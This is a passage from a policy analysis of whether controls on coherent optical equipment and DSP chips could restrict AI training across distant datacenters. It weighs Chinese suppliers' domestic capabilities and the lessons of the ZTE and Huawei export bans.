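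The faster standards continue this approach. Converge Digest's *OIF releases 800ZR coherent interface implementation agreement* reports that different vendors' 800ZR modules first worked together in a public demonstration in 2024. The OIF published 1600ZR in September 2026 and planned another multi-vendor demonstration for later that month, according to 01net's *OIF Releases Critical 1600ZR Coherent Interface IA* (2026), a copy of the OIF's press release. For longer routes, slides Ciena presented at a 2026 ITU workshop list ZR+ formats at 800 Gb/s and 1.6 Tb/s for about 1,000 km.

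With an open line system, a customer refused by one module maker can buy from another without replacing the amplifiers. Heavy Reading's *Making IPoDWDM a Reality* (2024), an analyst report hosted by the router maker Juniper, notes that several suppliers sell 400ZR modules. A restriction would therefore have to cover every maker of compatible modules and the distributors and resellers who stock them. This argument is weaker against a rule that all the DSP makers follow, because standards don't create new DSP makers.

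A restriction on sales would also not cover the modules already in use. At 400 Gb/s per wavelength, the 671-billion-parameter model needs three wavelengths to exchange data at every step, which takes six modules, one at each end of each wavelength. If 200,000 modules of that speed were in service, which is probably an underestimate given annual shipments, 0.1% of them would be enough for 33 such links. A cloud company could take six from its spares or move them from a link that carries backups.

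Older equipment would also work. Carriers have used coherent transponders at 100 Gb/s since about 2010, many of them on routes of more than 1,000 km. The same exchange would take 22 transponders and 11 wavelengths, which would fit easily within the 80 or so channels of a typical older line system. The transponders would use more space and power, but not enough to matter beside a datacenter full of AI chips. As carriers upgrade to 400 and 800 Gb/s, they have more of the old units to sell.

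On short routes, operators can avoid coherent equipment. They already have a financial reason to, since coherent 800 Gb/s campus modules cost more than ten times as much as other modules, according to a SemiAnalysis analysis of Nvidia H100 clusters. Ethernet has had a 100 Gb/s direct-detect format for links of up to 40 km since 2010. Eleven of these links, each on its own pair of fibers, could carry an exchange at every training step between two Google sites around Omaha that are about 24 km apart.

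Slower signals travel further before dispersion corrupts them, because they span a narrower range of wavelengths and their symbols last longer. At a tenth of the symbol rate, each symbol overlaps about a hundredth as many of its neighbors. Direct-detect modules at 10 Gb/s have therefore long covered 80 km, and one such link would be just enough to carry the 9 Gb/s average. An operator trying to avoid a limit would have other options too, so any limit would probably restrict operators less in practice than on paper.

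### What the extra capacity is worth

Companies buy far more capacity than these minimums, and supporters of controls take that as evidence that the companies need it. Internet2's 57.6 Tb/s link has more than 50 times the average bandwidth that the 671-billion-parameter model needs with an exchange at every step. Glenn K. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* quotes Microsoft's Scott Guthrie as saying that the company's AI network supports up to 400 terabits of bandwidth and allows large training runs across regions. Techstrong IT reports that Meta's network reaches 16 to 48 petabits per second between each pair of regions, but it describes the connected datacenters as adjacent, so the links may use few coherent modules.

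Those purchases are weaker evidence than they seem, because optics are cheap compared with chips. If a fast network adds 2 or 3 percent to the cost of a set of datacenters, it pays for itself even if it makes training only slightly more efficient. Companies evidently prefer to have the capacity, but they might train nearly as well without it, and some of it is for customer traffic or future models.

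A better argument is that slow links restrict how developers work. Meta has trained across buildings on more than 100,000 GPUs, and Li and colleagues say that its engineers consider only "lossless" ways of cutting traffic, which leave the mathematics of training unchanged, because they don't want the network to interfere with the people tuning and debugging the model. Past experience supports this caution. Patel and colleagues report that Google used asynchronous training widely in the 2010s, but developers returned to synchronous training, which exchanges gradients at every step, because newer kinds of model did not learn reliably without it. In 2024, GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Grok were all trained synchronously.

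Slow links are a bigger handicap for some model designs than for others. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each word. Li and colleagues found that as the number of experts grows, the gradients grow so much that it can be better to put different layers of the model at different sites. The sites must then pass intermediate results back and forth many times within each step, and DiLoCo's occasional exchanges can't replace that traffic. A developer without fast links would have to avoid such designs or keep each copy of the model within one site.

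A control could therefore hinder a training run even if it never stopped one. On the evidence so far, the developer might need anywhere from almost no extra computing to about 50% more, and would also face extra engineering work and the risk that a large run fails. That could matter to a company racing its competitors. For a government trying to keep the total computing behind any one model below a fixed level, the control would only modestly reduce a large violation.

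Supporters can also reply that a limit on links would only need to complement other limits. If an agreement already registered chips and capped the computing at each site, restricting fast links would remove the easiest way to combine sites, and inspectors could concentrate on the harder ways. But regulators could not tighten the restriction enough to stop low-communication training. A rule strict enough to restrict 9 Gb/s connections would also restrict the ordinary internet connection of almost any datacenter. The traffic alarm in the 2026 prototype detected DiLoCo only because its limit was about a thousandth of 9 Gb/s and the chips it monitored had no other reason to exchange data.

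Controls on coherent equipment would most constrain developers who want to train models with many trillions of parameters across distant sites while exchanging gradients at every step. Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter run, if it exchanged gradients at every step, would need 13,800 transceivers even with the traffic spread evenly, far too many to come from spare stock.

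## What Chinese suppliers can make without foreign parts

A Chinese developer who wanted 13,800 transceivers would not need to find spare ones if Chinese factories could make new ones. Huawei and ZTE already sell complete long-distance systems, so blocking finished Western equipment would mostly send Chinese buyers to local vendors. Blocking the chips and lasers used in Chinese equipment would be a stronger control, but only for parts that China can't yet make.

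GFNDS (2025), a white paper published by a Chinese conference on future networks, lists coherent DSPs and coherent lasers as key parts that China still imports. Purple Mountain Laboratories, the component maker Accelink, several carriers and others wrote it. It describes domestic research as fast but the industry around it as immature. It also asks for more research funding, so its contributors had a reason to stress the gap. However, Accelink sells coherent modules and would have little to gain from understating what Chinese chips can do.

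### The makers and their DSPs

Huawei, ZTE and FiberHome sell complete systems. The router maker H3C also offers a line system with amplifiers, multiplexers and wavelength switches. According to GFNDS, it accepts ZR and ZR+ modules at up to 800 Gb/s. A Chinese buyer who lost access to Ciena and Nokia could therefore try at least four domestic vendors.

Accelink, Hisense Broadband and HGG make coherent modules, often with a DSP from the American company Marvell. Marvell (2022) announced that Hisense Broadband's first coherent pluggable module, a 400 Gb/s model, used Marvell's Deneb chip.

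The best-known Chinese optics companies, Innolight and Eoptolink, mainly make direct-detect modules. Together they have more than 60 percent of the world market for modules of 800 Gb/s and above, according to LightCounting figures in The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*. This shows that China can assemble and test optical modules in enormous numbers, but it is little evidence of what China can do in coherent technology. Even the direct-detect modules contain chips from Broadcom and Marvell and lasers from Lumentum and Mitsubishi Electric. Innolight and Eoptolink also have smaller coherent businesses. Marvell's *Five things to know about the future of long distance optics* lists Innolight and HGG among the module vendors that Marvell supplies with DSPs and other parts.

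| Maker | Source of its coherent DSPs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Own designs, from an undisclosed foundry | Cignal AI |
| ZTE | Own design at 100 Gb/s; probably outside suppliers at 400 and 800 Gb/s | ZTE's white papers |
| FiberHome | Own designs at 400 and 800 Gb/s | GFNDS |
| Accelink | Marvell and own designs | GFNDS |
| Hisense Broadband | Marvell at 400 Gb/s | Marvell |
| Eoptolink | Marvell at 400 Gb/s | GFNDS |

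FiberHome and Accelink belong to the same state-owned group, so their in-house DSPs may be a single design. If so, China has two established sources of fast coherent DSPs, Huawei and the FiberHome group, with ZTE trying to become a third.

### The DSP and its foundry

*Technical White Paper on Single-Wavelength 400G LH Optical Transport* (Feng and Chen, 2023) reported that ZTE had verified its own 100 Gb/s chips, was developing 400 Gb/s ones and had started early research on 800 Gb/s. *White Paper on 800G C+L Super-Large-Capacity Optical Transport Technology* (Yu and Yang, 2024) described 400 and 800 Gb/s DSPs as capabilities that ZTE was still strengthening. By then, ZTE had launched an 800 Gb/s pluggable module with a 5-nanometer DSP.

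Another company most likely designed that chip. Whoever designed it would have needed TSMC or Samsung to make it, since they were the only foundries then making 5-nanometer chips in volume. ZTE's fastest products of that generation therefore depended on a foreign foundry, and quite possibly a foreign designer.

Huawei's position is harder to establish because it designs its own DSPs but has not disclosed who makes them or on what process. Cignal AI notes that each increase in symbol rate has required the latest chip process. Huawei's sales brochure *全系列400G/800G解决方案* (2024) offers 80 wavelengths of 400 Gb/s in 12 terahertz of spectrum. ZTE's equivalent runs at about 128 billion symbols per second and uses a 5-nanometer chip. Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, so it may have used chips stockpiled before then or moved production to China.

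SMIC is the obvious Chinese foundry for making coherent DSPs. Analysts who took apart a Huawei phone in 2023 found a 7-nanometer-class processor that SMIC had made without extreme ultraviolet machines. This process is old by Western standards, but Ciena's flagship DSP of 2020 was also a 7-nanometer chip, and it could reach 800 Gb/s on shorter routes. If SMIC's process suits coherent DSPs as well as it suits phone processors, Huawei could build roughly the equivalent of Ciena's 2020 product, and perhaps something better with newer algorithms.

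A less experienced company would need more than access to the foundry. A coherent DSP contains extremely fast converters between digital and analog signals, which take up to 170 billion samples per second at 130 billion symbols per second, according to Feng and Chen. GFNDS lists low-power converters among the chips China most needs to develop. The most powerful forms of constellation shaping also remain proprietary to a few chip companies, GFNDS says, and those companies are unlikely to share them through open standards.

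Making enough chips is a much smaller obstacle. Suppose a Chinese-made DSP measures 200 square millimeters and 70 percent of the chips are defective, which would be a terrible yield. A standard 300-millimeter wafer has room for about 300 such chips, so it would provide about 90 good ones. Two wafers would provide enough DSPs for the 144 transceivers on Internet2's 57.6 Tb/s link. The 200,000 modules that Cignal AI forecast for the whole 800 Gb/s ZR market in 2026 would take about 2,200 wafers, while a large chip plant processes tens of thousands every month.

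DSPs would therefore take very little capacity away from phone processors or AI chips. A limit on SMIC's output could stop China from making millions of advanced AI chips and still leave it enough DSPs to connect its existing sites. To deny China those DSPs, other governments would have to prevent Huawei from having SMIC make any working DSP design, and it is doubtful that they still can.

### Lasers and other optical parts

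The laser in a coherent transceiver must keep a very steady frequency, because any fluctuation changes the phase of the light, just as encoding data does. Engineers measure this fluctuation as linewidth, and a narrower linewidth is better.

Shen (2026), in *Ultra-High-Speed Optical Transceivers and Core Components*, describes a ZTE laser with a linewidth of 30 kilohertz, which Shen considers narrow enough for long routes. It can tune across 240 wavelengths in the C and L bands, twice the range of the usual design. The description is ZTE's own and includes no production figures. The laser uses a silicon filter to select the color, but ZTE still has to obtain a light-emitting chip made of indium phosphide or a similar material.

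*通信光互联行业* (Shi, 2026), an analyst's report for the brokerage Dongxing Securities, is more optimistic and finds no generation gap between the newest Chinese and foreign continuous-wave lasers. Those lasers mostly supply light for direct-detect modules with silicon chips. They don't need to tune across a band or keep as narrow a linewidth as coherent lasers do, so they are weak evidence about coherent lasers. GFNDS is probably the best guide to what Chinese companies were buying in 2025, and Shen's article is probably the best guide to what one of them could now use instead.

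Chinese makers have more choice in modulators. GFNDS compares three materials by the highest symbol rate they can support:

| Material | Approximate limit, symbols per second | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Below 200 billion | Distorts complex formats |
| Indium phosphide | 260 billion | Limited to the C and L bands |
| Thin-film lithium niobate | Over 300 billion | Still a young technology |

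The third drawback is inferred from ZTE's white papers, which in 2023 and 2024 described thin-film chips mostly as samples. By 2026, Shen reported that ZTE was combining thin-film lithium niobate modulators with silicon receivers in a transceiver running at 128 billion symbols per second. According to a study for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a national innovation center has put silicon optical chips for 100 to 400 Gb/s into industrial production. The study also reports that production lines are scattered, fabrication trails the best abroad, design software is missing and capacity for packaging at scale is weak.

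Even silicon, the slowest of the modulator materials, is fast enough for any DSP that SMIC could plausibly make on a 7-nanometer process. If foreign modulators were cut off, a Chinese maker might face higher costs and lower yields, but it could design around the loss. Raw materials are less of a problem for China than for other countries, because China is a major supplier of indium.

Optical switches that steer individual wavelengths are difficult to make, and American companies have long been leading suppliers. Huawei's brochure describes its own switch for the C and L bands, which uses a liquid-crystal panel to redirect each wavelength separately, but doesn't identify the panel's maker. Carriers need these switches where many routes meet, but a link between two datacenters can work with just a multiplexer at each end. Feng and Chen say multiplexers for the wider band are easy to make.

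Chinese companies already make amplifiers for the C band. The L band is harder because erbium-doped fiber amplifies less efficiently there. In 2023, ZTE had only samples of an amplifier for the full 6 terahertz of the extended L band. Huawei claims in a 2024 brochure that a new mix of dopants improves performance by half a decibel. Neither company had a product that amplified both bands in one fiber, and Yu and Yang said the necessary fiber was still at the research stage. An operator can use a separate amplifier for each band, or leave the L band empty and use more fibers.

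### What Chinese networks carry today

China's 400 Gb/s backbone is the main evidence of how Chinese equipment performs in deployment. Huawei's brochure describes a carrier's network that covers all 31 mainland provincial-level regions, with over 190,000 km of links. It connects the eight computing hubs of East Data, West Computing, a national program that places datacenters in western provinces with cheap power to serve the crowded east coast. Each fiber can carry 80 wavelengths of 400 Gb/s, or 32 Tb/s in total. Huawei doesn't name the carrier, but the description fits China Mobile.

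Smaller trials suggest that vendors other than Huawei can also do this. FiberHome's *A Great Leap Towards the Commercialization of 400G Network* (2023) reports that the company built a 400 Gb/s test network in Guangdong with China Unicom, using both bands. ZTE and China Mobile tested 400 Gb/s transceivers on a route from Ningbo to Guiyang, where Feng and Chen report error-free transmission over 2,800 km. GFNDS reports that in a China Telecom test, 400ZR routers from Nokia, Cisco and an unnamed Chinese vendor all worked over 50 km without amplifiers and 100 km with them.

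| System or test | Rate per wavelength | Distance without regeneration | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, long-distance product | 400 Gb/s | Over 6,000 km | Company brochure |
| Huawei, higher-capacity format | 400 Gb/s | Over 3,000 km | Company brochure |
| Huawei, short-distance product | 800 Gb/s | 80 km | Company brochure |
| ZTE with China Mobile | 400 Gb/s | 2,800 km | Test on an existing network |
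| Purple Mountain Laboratories, pluggable module in a router | 400 Gb/s | Over 2,000 km | Test on a research network |
| Ciena with Lumen | 1,200 Gb/s | 3,050 km | Reported by Converge Digest |

The longest distances are records and exceed ordinary reach. FiberHome's *400G QPSK New Breakthrough* (2023) also claims 6,000 km, for a module the company says it developed itself. ZTE doubled its 2,800 km to 5,600 km by adding low-noise amplification and using up the safety margin operators normally keep. When Feng and Chen simulated ordinary fiber and amplifiers with a margin of at least 2 decibels, a 400 Gb/s system like Huawei's reached 1,800 km. That is less than a third of the figure in Huawei's brochure, but long enough for most routes between Chinese computing hubs.

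Carriers are deploying 800 Gb/s links mostly on shorter routes. In March 2025, ZTE and China Telecom announced a trial of 80 wavelengths at 800 Gb/s each on a live network, according to *Joint Release of World’s First C+L Band Integrated 80×800G WDM Trial Results* (2025), a ZTE-sponsored feature in Optical Connections. A year later, Shen wrote that carriers were deploying 800 Gb/s within metropolitan areas, while long-distance 800 Gb/s and metropolitan 1.6 Tb/s were still in development.

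Ciena is therefore about a generation ahead on long routes. A Ciena wavelength on Lumen's network carries three times as much data as ZTE's over a similar distance, and Ciena already sells a 1.6 Tb/s transceiver. The gap is smaller in pluggable modules. Nokia's 800 Gb/s DSP runs at up to 135 billion symbols per second and ZTE's 800 Gb/s module at about 130 billion, though Nokia's chip uses a newer process and should need less power. 400 Gb/s is also still in use in the United States. IEEE ComSoc's *Lumen deploys 400G on a routed optical network* describes Lumen rolling out services at that rate in more than a dozen American markets.

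These comparisons measure what Chinese vendors can sell using some foreign parts. None of the tests shows that a system would perform equally well with only Chinese parts. ZTE's 2,800 km result depended on a 5-nanometer DSP that China could not then make in volume. Huawei's backbone is better evidence of independence because the company has worked under tight chip restrictions for years, but the network could still depend partly on chips stockpiled earlier.

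### What an older DSP costs

A DSP made on an older process uses more power for the same calculations. According to Feng and Chen, moving a design from 7 to 5 nanometers typically cuts its power by 30 percent, and moving it on to 3 nanometers cuts the remainder by 20 percent. The 7-nanometer version would therefore draw about 1.8 times as much power as the 3-nanometer one. It would also cover about three times the area. A 16-nanometer version would draw about 4.5 times as much power as the 3-nanometer one.

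The extra heat matters most in pluggable modules. Feng and Chen list limits of 15 to 30 watts for the common form factors, compared with 90 watts for an early 5-by-7-inch transponder unit. A vendor with an older DSP might have to lower the data rate, remove some error correction or put the chip in a transponder shelf.

The transceivers' electricity use would hardly matter to a state. WhiteFiber's 136 Tb/s link would need 680 transceivers at 400 Gb/s. If each drew 90 watts, together they would draw about 61 kilowatts, or 0.06 percent of the power of a 100-megawatt datacenter. Epoch AI's 23-site training run would need 27,600 of these transceivers if its traffic were spread over the whole training step. They would draw 2.5 megawatts in a network of datacenters using 10 gigawatts.

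An older DSP also cannot send data as far at a given rate. Inphi, which Marvell later bought, designed its 7-nanometer Canopus chip to send 400 Gb/s over 500 to 600 km and 200 Gb/s over longer routes, according to Gazettabyte's *The era of 400G coherent pluggables finally emerges*. Marvell's later Orion chip can send 400 Gb/s about 2,000 km and 800 Gb/s about 500 km, according to Marvell's *Coherent Optical DSPs*.

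Better engineering can extend the reach of an old chip. IEEE ComSoc's *NeoPhotonics CFP2-DCO Module Transmission of 400Gbps over 1500 km* reports that NeoPhotonics, which Gazettabyte lists as a Canopus customer, sent 400 Gb/s over 1,500 km using production modules with improved firmware. The test ran on the company's own testbed with 19 amplifiers. A working network must allow for older fiber, more connectors and repairs, so the designed reach is a safer assumption.

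The operator can also slow each wavelength down. Feng and Chen's simulations show how little this costs in fiber:

| Symbols per second | Rate per wavelength | Spectrum used | Wavelengths | Reach | Capacity per fiber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 billion | 200 Gb/s | 6 THz | 80 | 2,550 km | 16 Tb/s |
| 128 billion | 400 Gb/s | 6 THz | 40 | 2,775 km | 16 Tb/s |
| 128 billion | 400 Gb/s | 12 THz | 80 | 1,800 km | 32 Tb/s |
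| 91.6 billion | 400 Gb/s | 12 THz | 120 | 825 km | 48 Tb/s |

With the slower DSP, a fiber carries as much data in the same 6 terahertz of spectrum as it does with the faster one, and the signal reaches 92 percent as far. Each slower wavelength takes up less spectrum, so twice as many fit. The operator pays for twice as many transceivers and the space and power they need, but does not have to dig a new trench.

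A Chinese operator using 7-nanometer DSPs would need two fiber pairs to match Internet2's 57.6 Tb/s over 300 km, where Internet2 uses one. At 400 Gb/s per wavelength, the link would need 144 wavelengths and 288 transceivers, and Feng and Chen's plan for routes of this length fits 80 wavelengths on each fiber. Matching WhiteFiber's 136 Tb/s would take 340 wavelengths. With 64 on each fiber, as in the ordinary C band, they would fit on six pairs, which is what WhiteFiber's 12 strands provide.

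Over 1,500 km, the operator would have to drop to 200 Gb/s, and the same 57.6 Tb/s would take 288 wavelengths, 576 transceivers and four fiber pairs. A newer system at 400 Gb/s would need half the transceivers and two pairs. But it would fill both bands, and today's systems usually have separate amplifiers for each band and direction, so either design would need eight amplifiers at every site along the route. The older system could avoid L-band amplifiers, which Chinese makers have found harder to produce.

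Some Chinese researchers favor using more fibers regardless of any chip shortage. Li, Zhou and Xin (2025), in *Evolution and Challenges of Algorithms and Chip in Longhaul Optical Transmission Systems*, calculate that a long-distance wavelength of 1.6 or 3.2 Tb/s would need more than 500 billion symbols per second if it kept today's simple format. They doubt this is feasible, and propose dividing each signal between adjacent wavelengths in one fiber and running several fibers in parallel, since a cable can contain hundreds or thousands. The fibers would share lasers and amplifiers to save money. Lighting more fiber pairs with existing equipment would not require the new kinds of amplifiers and modules that this design needs.

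China's three large carriers are state-owned, so the government could assign them the work and the fiber. An older DSP would limit a private company much more in a city with only two or four available fiber pairs. A commercial buyer would also care about paying for twice as many modules, while a government trying to keep an AI program going probably would not.

### Supplying China's own AI sites

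China can very probably connect its own AI sites with domestic equipment at 400 Gb/s per wavelength. Huawei sells the complete system, the backbone between the computing hubs exists, and using older chips would require more transceivers but not unreasonable amounts of fiber or power. The 27,600 DSPs for Epoch AI's hypothetical network would take only about 300 wafers, even at the very low yield assumed above. The main uncertainty is whether SMIC can make Huawei's DSPs now or still has to start production.

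Chinese carriers have also begun to train models over such links. In July 2025, China Mobile trained a 70-billion-parameter model across computing centers using 800 Gb/s wavelengths, with different layers of the model at different sites. GFNDS gives an effective computing efficiency of over 98 percent. It doesn't name the DSP's supplier, so the test is better evidence of demand and network engineering than of independence from foreign chips.

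A cut-off could still disrupt supply for a year or two. Accelink, Hisense Broadband and Eoptolink would lose Marvell's DSPs, and ZTE might lose its foundry. Their customers would turn to Huawei, which would have to expand production and qualify its modules in other companies' routers. Chinese cloud companies planning to plug coherent modules straight into their switches might need transponder shelves instead. Those delays would affect ordinary telecom and cloud users first, because the government could reserve the available equipment for AI sites.

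The cut-off would also send customers that now prefer Marvell to Huawei and FiberHome. GFNDS already recommends building a stable domestic supply of DSPs and coherent optics, and an embargo would remove the commercial argument against paying for it. The United States might gain a temporary delay but permanently lose Marvell's place inside Chinese modules. That trade could be worthwhile if a short period was decisive, but it would be a poor one for a limit meant to last a decade.

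### Supplying third countries

If Western vendors refused to supply a developer in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, the developer could ask Huawei or ZTE for a system. There is less evidence of recent sales of their fast equipment abroad than in China. Feng and Chen say ZTE helped the Turkish carrier Turkcell deploy the first commercial system using 12 terahertz of spectrum. Yu and Yang name Globe in the Philippines and Viettel in Vietnam as carriers that wanted tests at 800 Gb/s, which shows interest but not a sale.

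ZTE would be easier to stop than Huawei. If ZTE's fast DSPs come from TSMC or Samsung, the United States could use the foreign direct product rule to restrict the finished equipment wherever ZTE delivers it. ZTE could switch to slower chips, but it would have to redesign the product and persuade the customer to accept it. Huawei has already lost access to the foundry that such a rule would threaten. If SMIC or a stockpile supplied enough chips, Huawei could fill an order for a few hundred transceivers with little effect on its Chinese customers.

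The United States could better stop such a sale by using the buyer's need for AI chips. If Washington made it a condition of export licenses, a developer who depends on Nvidia chips could lose access to them for buying Huawei optics. Such pressure has worked before. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems around the time that Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The threat would have much less effect on a country that used Chinese AI chips or already had all the Nvidia chips it needed.

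Controls aimed at third countries are less effective because buyers there have a Chinese alternative, but they still have some effect. Carriers that have installed Ciena or Nokia line systems might hesitate to add Huawei transceivers, since testing the combination takes time and their governments may worry about security. But an open line system can carry wavelengths from another vendor's transceivers, and a determined buyer could run the Chinese system on separate fibers.

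### Huawei and ZTE inside an agreement

If China accepts the limit, however, the four largest vendors would all be subject to governments inside the agreement. These vendors, Huawei, Ciena, Nokia and ZTE, account for over 80 percent of systems revenue. Most of the smaller makers are in countries allied with the United States. A buyer outside the agreement that was refused equipment would have almost nowhere else to order a new long-distance system, and would have to rely on used equipment, smuggling or low-communication training.

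Shared licensing would also remove the commercial penalty for complying. When only American and European companies have to turn a customer away, Huawei can take the sale. Under a common rule, Ciena and Huawei would each have a strong reason to report the other's forbidden deliveries. Vendors often learn who won a contract they bid for, so they would detect some violations without an inspector.

Inside China, the scheme would depend on declarations by companies that the government controls or can instruct. Beijing could order Huawei to build transceivers with no registered serial numbers. Inspectors could not realistically rule this out at the foundry, since the two wafers needed for an Internet2-sized link would go unnoticed among the thousands that a plant processes every day or week. They would have a better chance at the datacenters, where they could trace fibers and count the transceivers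 in use.

Imported parts could provide another check on how many modules Chinese companies make. Every transceiver needs a laser and a DSP, so delivery records from Lumentum and Marvell would help show whether Chinese module makers had declared a plausible number. The records would not cover Huawei's own chips, and some imported parts would end up as spares or scrap. The check would also become less useful as China replaced foreign lasers and DSPs. An embargo today would speed up that replacement, so it could leave a future agreement with fewer outside records for checking declarations.

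No Chinese official appears to have taken a public position on licensing optical links or reporting their capacity, but Chinese companies take part in the technical bodies that would have to write the specifications. According to GFNDS, Accelink was a founding member of the group behind a ZR+ standard, Huawei has led work on optical standards at the ITU, and China Mobile led the IEEE's 20 km standard for 800 Gb/s Ethernet. Their engineers could probably agree with Western ones on a reporting format, though their government might not let anyone read the reports.

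Beijing's response to American restrictions in August 2026 suggests that inspections would be hard to negotiate. According to The Next Web, on the day Reuters' report of the FCC's draft ban shook Chinese optics shares, the Commerce Ministry barred an American company, Compliance Testing LLC, from doing business in China because it had worked with the FCC. The ministry also stopped American companies from doing follow-up factory inspections for China's compulsory product certification, leaving the work to auditors outside the United States. These measures were retaliation in a trade dispute, so they are only indirect evidence about a treaty, but they suggest that Beijing might tolerate inspectors from a neutral country or an international body more readily than American ones.

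China would have more reason to join an agreement that limited American datacenters in the same way and let Huawei keep selling to permitted customers. An American export control presented as safety cooperation would do neither. Because China can probably equip its own links, it could leave an agreement and still connect its AI sites. The other parties could expose a violation and respond with chip restrictions, trade measures or sanctions, but they could not count on a shortage of coherent equipment to bring China back.

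## What happened when ZTE, Huawei and Russia were cut off

The United States cut ZTE off from American technology in 2018 and did the same to Huawei in stages in 2019 and 2020. Western vendors left Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. ZTE stopped operating within weeks. Huawei kept selling optical systems, and Russia still builds long-distance networks. These cases are the best available evidence of how quickly a cut-off works in this industry and how long its effects last, although none of them involved links between AI sites.

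### ZTE's 89 days

In March 2017, ZTE admitted 380 violations of US export rules, most of them connected with selling American equipment to Iran and North Korea. Its settlement with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included a seven-year ban on receiving American goods, which BIS suspended on condition that ZTE told the truth from then on. ZTE then claimed to have disciplined 39 employees, but had paid nearly all of them their full bonuses. BIS activated the ban on April 15, 2018. *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* quotes ZTE's warning, made in a plea for leniency, that a ban "would effectively destroy the Company".

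ZTE was right about the order's short-run effect. On May 9, 24 days after the order, the company reported in its *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) that its major operating activities had ceased.

According to an analysis Cignal AI published soon after the order, ZTE could no longer build optical equipment or add capacity to systems already in the field. Only American companies sold the tunable lasers it needed and the switches that steer individual wavelengths. ZTE bought coherent DSPs from Acacia, which was then independent of Cisco. Lightwave's *What's next for ZTE, and optical suppliers, after ban?* (2018) named two other possible sources, the Japanese company NEL and Huawei's chip subsidiary, HiSilicon, though HiSilicon had little reason to help a competitor. Cignal AI's contacts in Japan all said their companies would not supply ZTE while they waited for guidance from their government.

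ZTE also had few spare parts left when the 2018 ban came. BIS had first banned it in March 2016 and relented after three weeks. Cignal AI says the scare led Chinese companies to buy far more components than they needed until early 2017. After the settlement, they thought the danger had passed and stopped stockpiling. A government could not count on finding a Chinese vendor so unprepared again.

On May 13, President Trump wrote that he was working with Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business, because too many jobs in China had been lost. A new settlement followed on June 8. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018), ZTE paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow, and the bureau lifted the ban on July 13.

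Reuters' *China's ZTE posts 1.1 billion first-half loss* (2018) reported that ZTE's first-half revenue fell by 27 percent. The $1 billion penalty equaled most of the loss, so the loss overstates the damage from the stoppage. ZTE expected to be profitable again by the third quarter, according to *ZTE loses another billion bucks but expects a profit in Q3* (2018). Cignal AI had predicted in April that ZTE would not last a year without American technology, but the ban ended after 89 days, so the prediction was never tested.

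ZTE has since recovered its market position, ranking fourth in optical systems in 2025, according to Signal Integrity Journal. But its 800 Gb/s module of 2024 still used a foreign-made DSP, six years after the ban exposed the danger of depending on foreign suppliers. The 2018 settlement also put ZTE on probation until 2028. If ZTE breaks the terms before then, BIS can impose a new ten-year ban.

### ZTE's customers bought from Huawei

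ZTE supplied about a third of China's optical transport equipment, so the ban was also a test of what happens to networks when a major vendor disappears. Chinese carriers kept spending during the ban, although Cignal AI had expected them to hold back until ZTE returned. Cignal AI's *Huawei Reports Record Revenue in China During ZTE Shutdown* (2018) found that Huawei's optical sales in China reached an all-time high that quarter.

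Total optical spending in China fell 13 percent from a year earlier according to Dell'Oro, as reported in Lightwave's *ZTE ban depresses 2Q18 optical network systems sales* (2018), and 17 percent according to Adams (2018) in *Global Optical Equipment Market Down but EMEA Up*. If the market would otherwise have been flat and ZTE sold nothing, spending should have fallen by a third. The smaller fall suggests that other vendors replaced roughly half to three-fifths of ZTE's sales within a quarter. That estimate is probably a little high, because ZTE was still doing business in early April, but carriers clearly did not have to wait long for an alternative.

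For a control on AI links, the effect on ZTE's customers matters more than the effect on ZTE, because such a control would aim to deprive an operator of a link. The ban worked against ZTE, but its customers mostly needed only to switch to a domestic supplier of similar size that was still free to buy American parts.

### Huawei's sixteen months

BIS added Huawei to the Entity List on May 16, 2019, so American companies needed a license to sell to it and could expect a refusal. *Battle Damage Assessment of U.S. Actions Toward Huawei (2019–2020)* (Fairman, O'Saben et al., 2022) describes the two large gaps that remained. Foreign companies could still use American technology to make chips to Huawei's designs until BIS changed the foreign direct product rule on May 15, 2020. They could also sell Huawei standard products made with that technology until BIS extended the rule on August 17, 2020.

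The May change also included a grace period. Covington's *Commerce Department Amends Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Further Restricting Transfers to Huawei* (2020) notes an exception for items already in production, which gave foundries such as TSMC until mid-September to deliver them. Huawei therefore had 16 months between the first restriction and the loss of its main foundry, while ZTE had no such interval.

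Sales by NeoPhotonics, a California maker of lasers, modulators and receivers for coherent transceivers, show how Huawei could use the time. In May 2019, NeoPhotonics cut its revenue forecast for the quarter by $13 million, according to Lightwave's *NeoPhotonics, II-VI comment on Huawei ban* (2019). But Huawei still accounted for 44 percent of its revenue, or about $45 million, in the third quarter of 2020, according to Semiconductor Today's *NeoPhotonics' non-Huawei revenue grows 18% in Q4* (2021). In the fourth quarter, after BIS had closed the second gap, NeoPhotonics had no revenue from Huawei.

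In 2020, Huawei bought about $148 million of parts from NeoPhotonics, all of it by the end of September. Huawei put some of those parts straight into equipment for customers, and how many it stored is not public. The Entity List alone had done little to reduce this part of Huawei's supply, so it was the foreign direct product rule that stopped it, within weeks. The stop may not have been permanent, because NeoPhotonics was developing products that complied with the new rules and expected to resume modest shipments.

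Huawei lost other optical parts sooner. Lightwave's *Huawei, suppliers react to Entity List ban* (2019) reports that Lumentum stopped shipping to Huawei in May 2019. Acacia Communications (2019) said that Huawei had provided less than 1.5 percent of its revenue the year before. Huawei did not need Acacia's DSPs because it designed its own, and it could keep ordering those from its foundry until 2020, whereas ZTE lost its DSP supply on the first day it was cut off.

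Huawei has not said how many DSPs it stored, but it could have stored a large supply because optical equipment needs so few chips. If 70 percent of the chips worked, a thousand wafers would yield about 210,000 DSPs, enough for a year of the whole industry's 800 Gb/s ZR shipments. A large foundry can process that many wafers in about a day. Phones use tens of millions of processors a year, too many for any company to stockpile for long.

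This probably helps explain why the damage was so uneven. In 2021, Huawei's consumer sales roughly halved, partly because it had sold its Honor phone brand, while its sales to carriers fell by only about 7 percent. Fairman and colleagues conclude that the sanctions did severe damage, and the evidence supports this for the company as a whole. But that evidence is mostly about phones, total revenue and reputation, with little about optical equipment.

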